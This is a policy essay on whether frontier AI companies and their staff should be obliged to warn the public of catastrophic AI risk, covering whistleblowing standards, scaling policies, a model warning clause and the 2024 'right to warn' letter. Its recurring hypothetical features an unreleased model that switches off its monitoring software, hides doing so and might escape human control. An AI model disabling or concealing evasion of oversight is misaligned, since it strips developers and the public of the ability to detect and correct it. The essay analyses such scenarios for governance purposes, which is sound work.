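# Should AI developers be obliged to warn the public as a last resort?

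## What a public alarm is and who might owe one

A public alarm is a deliberate statement to the public, by an AI company or its staff, that AI poses a catastrophic danger needing action now. Catastrophic here means a risk of mass death or of lasting loss of human control. The companies concerned are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People at these companies already speak about such dangers, and in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned to do so. An obligation would go further by requiring them to warn the public. The obligation that people usually propose has a last-resort condition, meaning that it would apply only when internal channels and governments had failed, or when there was no time to try them.

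Suppose a frontier developer is testing an unreleased model that repeatedly switches off the software monitoring it and then hides having done so. The chief executive and the head of safety come to believe that this model, or a rival's model of similar strength, could escape human control within six months. They brief officials in Washington, but two months later the company can see no sign that the officials have acted. Who now has to say what, and to whom?

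### The parts of an obligation to warn

An obligation to warn needs a holder, a trigger (the belief or evidence that sets it off), a recipient and some content. It may also require an act to go with the warning, such as halting the work. Parts of this scheme are not new. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) lists the whistleblower, the complaint and the party who receives it among the elements of whistleblowing. If a promise does not specify one of the parts, everyone in the invented case can honestly conclude that the duty is someone else's or has not begun yet.

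The duty to warn could fall on the company, its board or an individual, and it differs in each case. An employee who publishes the company's test results usually breaks a confidence, whereas a company that publishes its own does not. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who reports what he or she "justifiably believes" to be serious wrongdoing to someone he or she is not authorised to contact. On that definition, a chief executive who announces the danger on the company's behalf is not a whistleblower. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, points out that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison, and asks whether speaking up is therefore supererogatory, meaning good but beyond the call of duty. That doubt is much weaker for a corporation, although an alarm about its own product could cost its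 shareholders a great deal. A board can overrule a chief executive who prefers silence, but it depends on management for most of what it knows.

A legal case offers a comparison for deciding who should receive the alarm. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, recounts how a patient at a University of California hospital told his doctors that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors notified campus police, the police let him go, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect other people when they know, or ought to know, that a patient is seriously likely to attack an identifiable person. By Lior's count, 29 US states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 permit therapists to warn. Lior is concerned with violent chatbot users rather than escaped models, but some of the difficulties apply to both. Tarasoff could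 be identified, and someone could have telephoned her family. In the invented case, everyone is a potential victim, and most people could do very little with the warning. Legislators, outside evaluators or competitors might be able to do more. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, explored how they could all pause if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

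The same case bears on whether a warning is enough. The court framed the duty as one to protect, which can require more than a warning, and Lior notes that jurisdictions have never agreed on how much more. A therapist has limited control over a patient, but the developer in the invented case can stop training its own model immediately, so it would be odd to warn the public and carry on training. It cannot stop the rival's model, though, and if the danger lies there, a warning may be most of what it can offer.

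"AI could kill everyone" and "our unreleased model disabled its monitoring in a fifth of test runs" are both warnings, but only the second gives an outsider something to check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* took the September 2026 statements seriously but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise." A useful alarm would presumably set out what the tests found, what the company expects to happen and by when, and what it wants people to do. The more of these details it includes, the more it reveals about the model.

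### Belief, imminence and governments "not acting"

How confident must someone be? OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company's rules for staff who see a problem, protects anyone with "a reasonable belief" that a safety concern needs more attention. The business ethicist Richard De George sets the bar far higher. On the version in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, an engineering ethics course, five conditions must hold:

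- the organisation will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
- the would-be whistleblower has told an immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective;
- he or she has exhausted the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger makes reasonable;
- he or she has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
- he or she has good reason to believe that going public will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

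Part of the gap between the two standards makes sense, since a duty to go outside the company should have a higher standard than an internal report. But the leaders in the invented case would easily meet OpenAI's standard and might never meet De George's. An impartial observer cannot rerun tests on a model that only the company has, and the leaders may have no strong reason to think an alarm would stop their rival.

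Setting a numerical threshold for a public alarm does not help much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Axios reported. Some readers will think a risk that high clearly justifies an alarm, while others will answer that it is one person's estimate about a whole technology and isn't based on any particular test result.

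A duty to warn must also specify whose belief triggers it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, one of the periodic public risk assessments it has committed to writing, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, saw both the report and non-public material. It wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of the argument doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high, but it shows how much two well-informed parties can disagree about what the same evidence establishes. If only a company's leaders can raise the alarm, an optimistic company never will, but letting any worried employee raise it would probably lead to many alarms.

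A duty that depends on what a company knows gives the company a reason to know less. Lior raises this problem with monitoring users, and expects courts to reject wilful blindness. Companies would have the same incentive to do less testing of their models for dangerous behaviour.

Another problem is that a strict test of imminence will often miss harms that are months away. OpenAI suspended a user's account in June 2025 after disturbing conversations with ChatGPT. It did not tell the police because it judged that the content did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. About eight months later, in February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which, according to Lior, nine people died, including the attacker. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented it.

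A warning about a dangerous model may help only if it comes well before the danger looks immediate, because laws and international agreements take time. Axios stressed that nobody in September 2026 was describing AI as an imminent threat; the fear was that AI would soon improve itself and become much harder to control. A duty to warn only of imminent threats would not have applied to any of those speakers. The European Union's (2019) directive on protecting whistleblowers uses looser wording, referring to an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. The "or" matters for AI because a danger could be obvious before anyone can say when the harm would occur.

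Deciding whether governments are "not acting" takes a good deal of judgement. On 14 September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year." On the same day, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee could advance that week. A day later, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence." A company could therefore cite the deadlock to justify sounding the alarm, or the talks to justify waiting.

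Officials may also be working on the problem in secret, or they may have listened carefully and disagreed. OpenAI tells its staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong when a decision rests on good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, and a government could fairly give a company the same answer. Deadlines would remove some of the vagueness. Under the EU directive, an authority has three months to give feedback on a report, or six in justified cases. A whistleblower who has seen no "appropriate action" by then may go public with legal protection, though someone still has to decide what counts as appropriate.

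### Alarms and other disclosures

Frontier developers already publish a good deal about risk, but little of it is alarm. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports online with some details redacted. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of these reports, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. This is routine safety reporting, which informs readers without asking them to do anything. An alarming test result could appear deep in such a report, in measured language, without anybody having raised an alarm.

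A confidential report to an official may contain the same evidence as a public alarm, but the public does not hear it. OpenAI's staff may go to outside authorities at any time without telling the company first. The company's policy lists the California Attorney General's hotline as one place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues.

A leak is also different from a public alarm. The philosopher Candice Delmas, writing about government secrets, treats a leak as an unauthorised disclosure, typically to a news outlet. A leaked product plan may warn nobody, and someone can raise an alarm without revealing confidential information. When OpenAI presented its *Raising Concerns Policy* to the public, it drew a similar distinction between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because most of the evidence that would satisfy De George's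 impartial observer is confidential.

Policy essays and open letters come closest to alarms, though reasonable people will disagree about whether some of them count. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, which is a request for an option in case risks grow. The next month, employees of several frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the drafters had separated preparing for an intervention from calling for one now, so that people who thought it was too early to act could still sign.

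By December the tone had sharpened. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. These were still mainly appeals for rules, whereas the leaders in the invented case would be saying that a particular danger is close and that the people responsible for dealing with it have failed.

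### The usual order of escalation

Warnings conventionally go first to a manager, then to the board, then to a regulator, and last to the public. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* gives De George's version of the internal steps, which start with the immediate supervisor, move up through management and, if necessary and possible, end with the board of directors.

Under its policy, the frontier developer OpenAI prefers that staff raise AI safety concerns in ordinary research and product discussions. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous reporting line. Compliance consults experts and may decide that the right people have already considered the matter. Otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Staff can go to outside authorities at any point,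 but the policy does not include warning the public as a step. It lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct, and only an appendix for the European Union mentions that the law may protect public disclosure.

Many whistleblowers follow roughly this order anyway. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites US Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three-quarters of award winners in the agency's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the problem internally.

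Reporting in that order takes time. Under the EU directive, an employer has up to three months to give feedback after acknowledging a report, and an authority then has three to six more. A worker who waited out both periods would wait six to nine months, and the leaders in the invented case thought they had six. But the directive also lets workers skip the employer and report straight to an authority. They can go straight to the public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or manifest, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively.

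All of these steps assume an individual with a superior to report to, which a company doesn't have. Once a company's board agrees that the danger is real, the only part of the last-resort condition left to meet is that government is not acting. The meaning of "not acting" therefore matters a great deal for a company's promise.

### What insiders can see

Outsiders mostly can't see the danger for themselves, which makes an obligation on insiders more important. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge long before a model reaches the public, because companies use their new models internally first. At that stage, only the staff who train, test and work with a model, and any evaluators the company lets in, know how it behaves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observed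 that most of what anyone learns about developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose, and that disclosure by employees is the exception. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the open letter that made the case for employees, started from this gap in knowledge.

A researcher with access to the evidence may know exactly how often a model evaded its monitor but have no special insight into whether this will end in disaster. Most employees also see only their own part of the work. Outsiders who lack the evidence have trouble telling a sincere warning from a sales pitch. Axios noted that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them.

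### Five positions

People who accept that insiders know more still disagree about what should follow from it. The main positions are these:

- Frontier developers should make an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition comes about, to warn the public when the trigger and the last-resort condition are both met.
- Individual staff should have a right to warn the public, and sometimes a duty, because a company may stay silent when it most needs to speak.
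- Warnings should go to governments and outside evaluators, who can examine confidential evidence and in some cases act on it.
- A company that warns must also stop, and the essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* goes as far as urging one developer to close and tell the world why.
- Public alarms do more harm than good, because the evidence is weak, the speakers have interests of their own, and every false alarm (a warning of an imminent catastrophe that was not in fact coming) makes the next warning easier to ignore.

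## The view that companies should promise in advance to warn the public

By the time the leaders in the invented case have to decide, almost every incentive favours silence. A public alarm could wreck a share offering, send customers to the rival and annoy the officials they still hope to persuade. They can easily justify each week of delay because another test is running or another meeting is scheduled. If the company had promised years earlier to speak in these circumstances, its leaders would have to either keep the promise or knowingly break it in front of their colleagues. They might still break it, but staying silent would be harder than if they had never promised.

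An advance promise would also let governments learn more from a company's silence. Today, officials learn little when a frontier developer says nothing, because it may have found nothing or may have found something frightening and kept quiet. Once a company has promised to speak when it sees certain things, its silence implies that it hasn't seen them, and officials who later learn otherwise will know it broke its promise. This only works if the conditions are specific, because officials would still learn little from silence after a promise to speak up "if things get bad enough". Specific conditions would also weaken the suspicion that a warning is marketing, because the company would be following a rule it wrote before it could gain anything from that particular warning.

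If a company had promised to warn the public, employees could report a failure to do so as a breach, whereas now they can only disagree with their managers about strategy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff can already report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company must investigate promptly and update its board on such reports every quarter. At least 200 employees see each final Risk Report without redactions, so a fair number of people could notice if the company's own conditions for a warning were met and it stayed silent.

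A promise would also make the company prepare, which may be its most useful effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that a written goal can achieve a lot inside a company. Anthropic wanted its models to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many teams with different managers and priorities, and he believes it would not have happened without something very like the policy. He doesn't think such a goal has to be ironclad, because companies will work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they have set in public. A company that had promised to warn would have to settle in advance who writes the warning, which evidence it can publish and which officials to call. Starting on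 this only after an alarming test result could delay the warning by weeks.

### If-then commitments

The obvious model for such a promise is the if-then commitment, in which a company says in advance what it will do if a particular sign of danger appears. People can agree on that response even if they disagree about how likely the danger is. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the idea to AI companies, proposed that developers name the observations that would show it was unsafe to keep training more powerful models, and set out the protections they needed.

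Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. It required the company to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passed a certain capability level, for example by knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic activated one set of these safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies that had followed Anthropic's example.

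To turn this into a duty to warn, a company would keep the "if" and make the "then" a public statement. METR's original proposal came quite close. It included an escape clause for a developer that had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger its rivals posed and had decided to keep scaling. According to the clause, which Karnofsky quotes, the developer should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling "is no longer safe", that the catastrophic risks are immediate, and that its own systems are among the causes. The list doesn't include the public, though a statement like that to a whole workforce would probably not stay private for long.

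Anthropic's early escape clauses also involved government. Williams and Freund write that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version covered any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under that version, if Anthropic lowered its safeguards in response, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, found that the RSP mentioned contacting governments only in a narrow case of this kind, and recommended that companies spell out when they would alert the authorities.

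It has proved difficult to tell when the condition that triggers such a promise has been met. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

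This ambiguity is a bigger problem for alarms than for safeguards. A company can add safeguards while it is unsure, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, and it bears most of the burden if it is wrong. Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability is a much weaker basis for asking the whole world to act. An alarm therefore probably needs to be triggered by something a model has done, such as switching off its monitoring, rather than by its general capability. People could then agree on what had happened, even if they still argued about what it meant.

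### What Anthropic has promised

The best-known company statement about raising an alarm is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). Anthropic wrote that AI safety could turn out to be fairly easy, hard but achievable, or essentially unsolvable. In the last case, its role would be to provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques could not prevent catastrophe, and "to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions" could work together to prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic warned that signs of this situation might be "sudden and hard to spot", and concluded that it should assume it might be facing this case unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

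This describes a role, and sincere readers could disagree about whether it is a promise. Anthropic neither named anyone to decide whether safety was unsolvable nor set a deadline for speaking. The condition also fits the invented case poorly, because one model could escape within months even if researchers would solve the general problem in ten years. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar conditional statement, which also depends entirely on what the company believes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay arguing for slower development, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

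The RSP is more concrete. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current. The policy generally uses catastrophic risk to mean the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so the term may cover more than mass death or lasting loss of human control.

Anthropic promises in the policy to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risks from other companies' models. This promise is useful because a company could otherwise keep pointing out that its rivals are no safer. But the acknowledgement would appear in a Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months, and the one from August 2026 was 186 pages long, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

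Anthropic must publish faster, within 30 days, if it determines that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. A model still in testing might not count as in internal use, so the invented case could fall outside this rule. Even if the rule applied, a technical document would satisfy it.

Another provision applies when Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, but justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models make little difference because rivals would carry on anyway. The Risk Report must then cover the steps the company took "to raise public awareness of the relevant risks" and to encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee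 the company, must also approve the report.

This provision is the closest the RSP comes to a duty to warn, since a high level of danger triggers it and the public is supposed to hear about it. However, Anthropic only has to report its steps, not take any particular one. A blog post and some meetings with legislators would presumably be enough. The provision also doesn't apply if the company thinks its models' benefits justify the risk on their own, without any comparison to rivals.

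The RSP explicitly mentions public notice in only one place, a provision on breaches of the policy. If Anthropic substantiates a staff report of a breach and it involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify its board and "may provide public notice of the same." The provision doesn't cover dangers that arise without a breach, such as a case where Anthropic has followed every rule in its policy but believes that its newest model is about to escape.

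Anthropic does publish some bad news. Its August Risk Report raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, credited the company with revealing some rather alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

Three months later, on 10 November, Anthropic added to the prospectus for its share offering that it had met the RSP's threshold for AI accelerating AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic intends this threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI at an increasing pace. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article, Zinner (2026) traced the change through successive versions of the prospectus and found no separate announcement in the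 company's newsroom or on its policy page, although Anthropic had said on 9 November that it planned to publish more soon about acceleration. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Meeting the threshold does not mean that catastrophe is imminent, so this wasn't a failure to warn of one. But the news first appeared in a document for investors, who have a right under securities law to be told about material risks. The public has no such right, and an advance promise would be one way to give it something similar.

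### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework among twelve such policies. Neither company promised in the 2025 version of its framework to warn the public of an approaching catastrophe.

OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge publicly that it had done so. The public would learn that OpenAI had changed its rules, and could infer that the company thought a rival was being reckless. Google DeepMind wrote that it aimed to inform the appropriate government authorities if one of its models reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This trigger suits the invented case better than anything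 in Anthropic's policy because it concerns the danger itself. However, the warning would go to a government rather than the public, and "aims to" is not a firm commitment.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a different sort of if-then commitment. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. That is a demanding promise to act, but a company could keep it without telling the public about any danger. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it published.

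### A model clause

A promise that filled these gaps might look something like this:

1. The company will publish a list of test findings that oblige it to assess whether a catastrophe is near. The list will include a model disabling its monitoring and concealing this. The head of safety must finish the assessment within seven days of any such finding.
2. The duty to warn begins when the chief executive and the head of safety both conclude that a model, whether the company's or a rival's, could cause mass death or lasting loss of human control within twelve months, and that existing safeguards would probably not prevent it. They may reach this conclusion without a listed finding. If only one of them reaches it, the board must decide within seven days, and if the board fails to decide, the duty begins.
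3. The company will immediately brief named government officials and request a particular action. If the officials have neither acted nor replied in writing with reasons after 30 days, the company will warn the public. A reasoned reply extends the period once, by another 30 days. If the company expects the harm within 60 days, it will warn officials and the public together.
4. The chief executive will sign the warning, and the company will publish it on its website and send it to news agencies. It will state what the tests found, what the company expects and when, what it wants others to do, and what it is doing itself. The company may withhold only details that would help someone cause harm.
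5. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company will receive every assessment without redactions, including those that end in a decision not to warn. The evaluator will publish an opinion on the evidence alongside any warning, and may publish one if it believes the company has wrongly stayed silent.
6. The company may weaken this clause only after six months' public notice, and never while an assessment is open.

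The exact numbers are guesses, and someone with experience of crisis planning could probably improve them. It matters more that the clause has numbers and that a failure to decide leads to a warning.

In the invented case, the model's behaviour is on the list, so the head of safety has a week to write an assessment. Both leaders already believe that a model could escape within six months. They brief the officials in Washington and send the evidence to the evaluator. If the officials do not respond, the company warns the public after one month. In the original story, the leaders were still waiting at that point. If the officials give reasons for doing nothing, or for doing something slower, the company warns the public after two months, which leaves about four months for somebody to act.

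The clause works less well when the warning is about a rival's model. The evaluator can inspect the company's own test results, but neither the evaluator nor the company has the rival's. The company would be arguing that a model of similar strength probably behaves in a similar way, which is plausible but which the rival could deny. A careful warning would separate what the company had observed from what it had inferred, so it would be less persuasive about the rival's model, which the company could not switch off, than about its own, which it could.

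The clause would also cause trouble if a government were working in secret. Suppose officials reply that they are acting, cannot say how, and need five months. The clause would require the company to go public after two, which might disrupt the measures it had asked for. A longer extension would avoid this, but it would let any government keep the company silent by sending a vague letter. One compromise would be to allow the extra time only if the evaluator saw what the government was doing and agreed that it was serious, though a government might never allow that.

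The clause is also deliberately written without De George's condition that going public must be likely to work. The leaders can't know how the public will react, and a company that waited until it was confident would probably never warn anyone. The clause leaves open whether the company must also halt its own work, as some people argue it must.

### The company judges its own trigger

Under any such promise, the people who would suffer from an alarm decide whether to raise it. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a real problem. Williams and Freund point out that the old RSP gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. A public alarm would also hurt the company, so it would have a similar incentive not to raise one.

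Honest people may also notice an acceleration late. According to Zinner, Anthropic first told investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The figures can also be close to a threshold. The threshold for automated research requires AI progress to double in speed, and METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August Risk Report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

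An outside evaluator can share a judgement like that with the company, though it would still be hard to make. There are precedents for the access this would need. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and expected the company to revise the public version afterwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR was able to state that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access is meant to resemble an employee's.

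The existing arrangements are still too weak for the clause. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's leaders, its board or the Trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. Williams and Freund conclude that in the meantime Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework." Reviewers also must not disclose confidential information, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions stopped METR from passing on forecasts for future models. Those forecasts would be central to any warning about the next six months. An evaluator could still publish its conclusion without the figures behind it, and the public would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That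 seems like an improvement, as long as the evaluator does not depend on the company for income.

### Companies can be slow to disclose

A company may honestly judge a problem to be serious and still take months to disclose it. In May 2025 Anthropic began using classifiers, filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its Risk Report on 14 August, about four months after closing it.

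The company may have had good reasons for the timing, such as needing to work out what had happened, and a fixed reporting schedule at least guarantees a place to disclose such problems. But four months is most of the time available in the invented case, and a company that discloses problems in periodic reports will tend to treat the next report as the deadline. The clause therefore counts its deadlines from the finding and the briefing, and ensures that an outsider gets the evidence before the company has finished deciding what to say.

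A seven-day assessment will contain more mistakes than a three-month one. A company might also respond to the deadline by defining the listed findings so narrowly that hardly anything counts. The evaluator could complain publicly about a narrow list, but under this clause it could not make the company change the list.

### Companies can rewrite their promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels." This looked like a firm promise to stop, and Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood it that way. She said in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that if Anthropic believed its tools had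 outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them."

Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this language. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical account in thezvi, says the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

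People disagree about how much of a promise this had been. The escape clauses had always made the commitment conditional in principle, and Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Karnofsky stresses that the company could always revise the policy, but he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Anyone relying on a promise to warn the public would want to know whether it had similar escape clauses.

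The RSP has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The board must approve any changes and consult the Trust, and Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. Under these rules alone, the company could delete a duty to warn on the day it was due to warn. The six-month notice period in the model clause is meant to prevent this, though a board determined to break the clause could break that requirement too. The notice period would still make it impossible to drop the duty quietly, since journalists and legislators would ask why a company wanted to be free not to warn the public.

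Anthropic's reason for giving up the pause is also much less persuasive when applied to a warning. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and may lose the influence and research opportunities it values. If it warns the public alone instead, it can keep its staff, models and competitive position while it waits for others to respond, although it may lose customers and investors, and the alarm might conceivably spur its rivals on.

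Karnofsky's deeper objection is that binding promises are hard to get right. He thinks pausing alone to help "sound the alarm" could someday be Anthropic's best option, but that this would depend on the evidence and politics of the time, so he doesn't think the company should commit to it now. He expects a long period in which companies cannot show that the risks are low or convincingly show that they are high. He fears that a company that stopped work during that period would mostly look as though it were crying wolf. In April 2026, Anthropic added an explicit statement to the RSP that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and described the change as a clarification.

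Karnofsky is writing about pauses, but the fear of crying wolf applies at least as strongly to warnings. The model clause tries to prevent false alarms by requiring the leaders to believe that safeguards would probably fail. Being unable to rule out a catastrophe would not be enough, so the company would stay silent through much of the uncertain period that Karnofsky describes. It might also stay silent when the danger was real but the evidence was still too weak to convince its leaders.

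## The view that staff have a right, and sometimes a duty, to warn

In the invented case, the leaders may keep waiting for the officials long after some of their staff have lost patience. Suppose one of these staff is a tester who watched the model switch off its monitoring. She knows her bosses briefed Washington two months ago, and she thinks the public should be told now. Employees of AI companies have campaigned for people like her to be free to speak without losing their jobs or savings. It is harder to settle whether she would be wrong to keep quiet, and philosophers of business and engineering were arguing about that question decades before anyone applied it to AI.

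### OpenAI's exit agreements

The campaign grew out of a dispute over contracts. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. In *Principles for the AGI race*, William Saunders, who left OpenAI after three years on the teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people, writes that the company threatened to take away leavers' vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned, if they said anything negative about it. For some people this equity was worth millions of dollars. He adds that OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current employees and refused to negotiate.

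Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to accept a lifelong ban on criticizing the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. OpenAI backed down after the press took up the story. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision.

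When agreements of this kind are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is contented or has been silenced, and they may be reassured by the general quiet. Saunders worried in particular about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises internally on whether a model is safe to release. He thought the company could dismiss a member who dissented and then pressure that person into agreeing not to discuss the matter with the public or the government.

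The agreements also backfired. Saunders had meant to leave fairly quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. He writes that the agreements broke his trust completely, and he became one of OpenAI's public critics.

### The four principles of the letter

On 4 June 2024, Saunders, Kokotajlo and 11 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

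The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because they focus on illegal activity. Bommasani and colleagues later gave the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which would clearly be risky but could break no law.

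The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. The first would bar a company from making or enforcing any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and from punishing such criticism by interfering with vested equity. This principle would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreements as Saunders describes them. It covers only "risk-related concerns", so a company could still stop a former employee from complaining about its products or its pay.

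The second principle is that staff should have a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Presumably "verifiably" means that staff could check for themselves that the system conceals who they are. This might not help the tester much, because if only six people saw the results, her managers could probably guess who had reported them.

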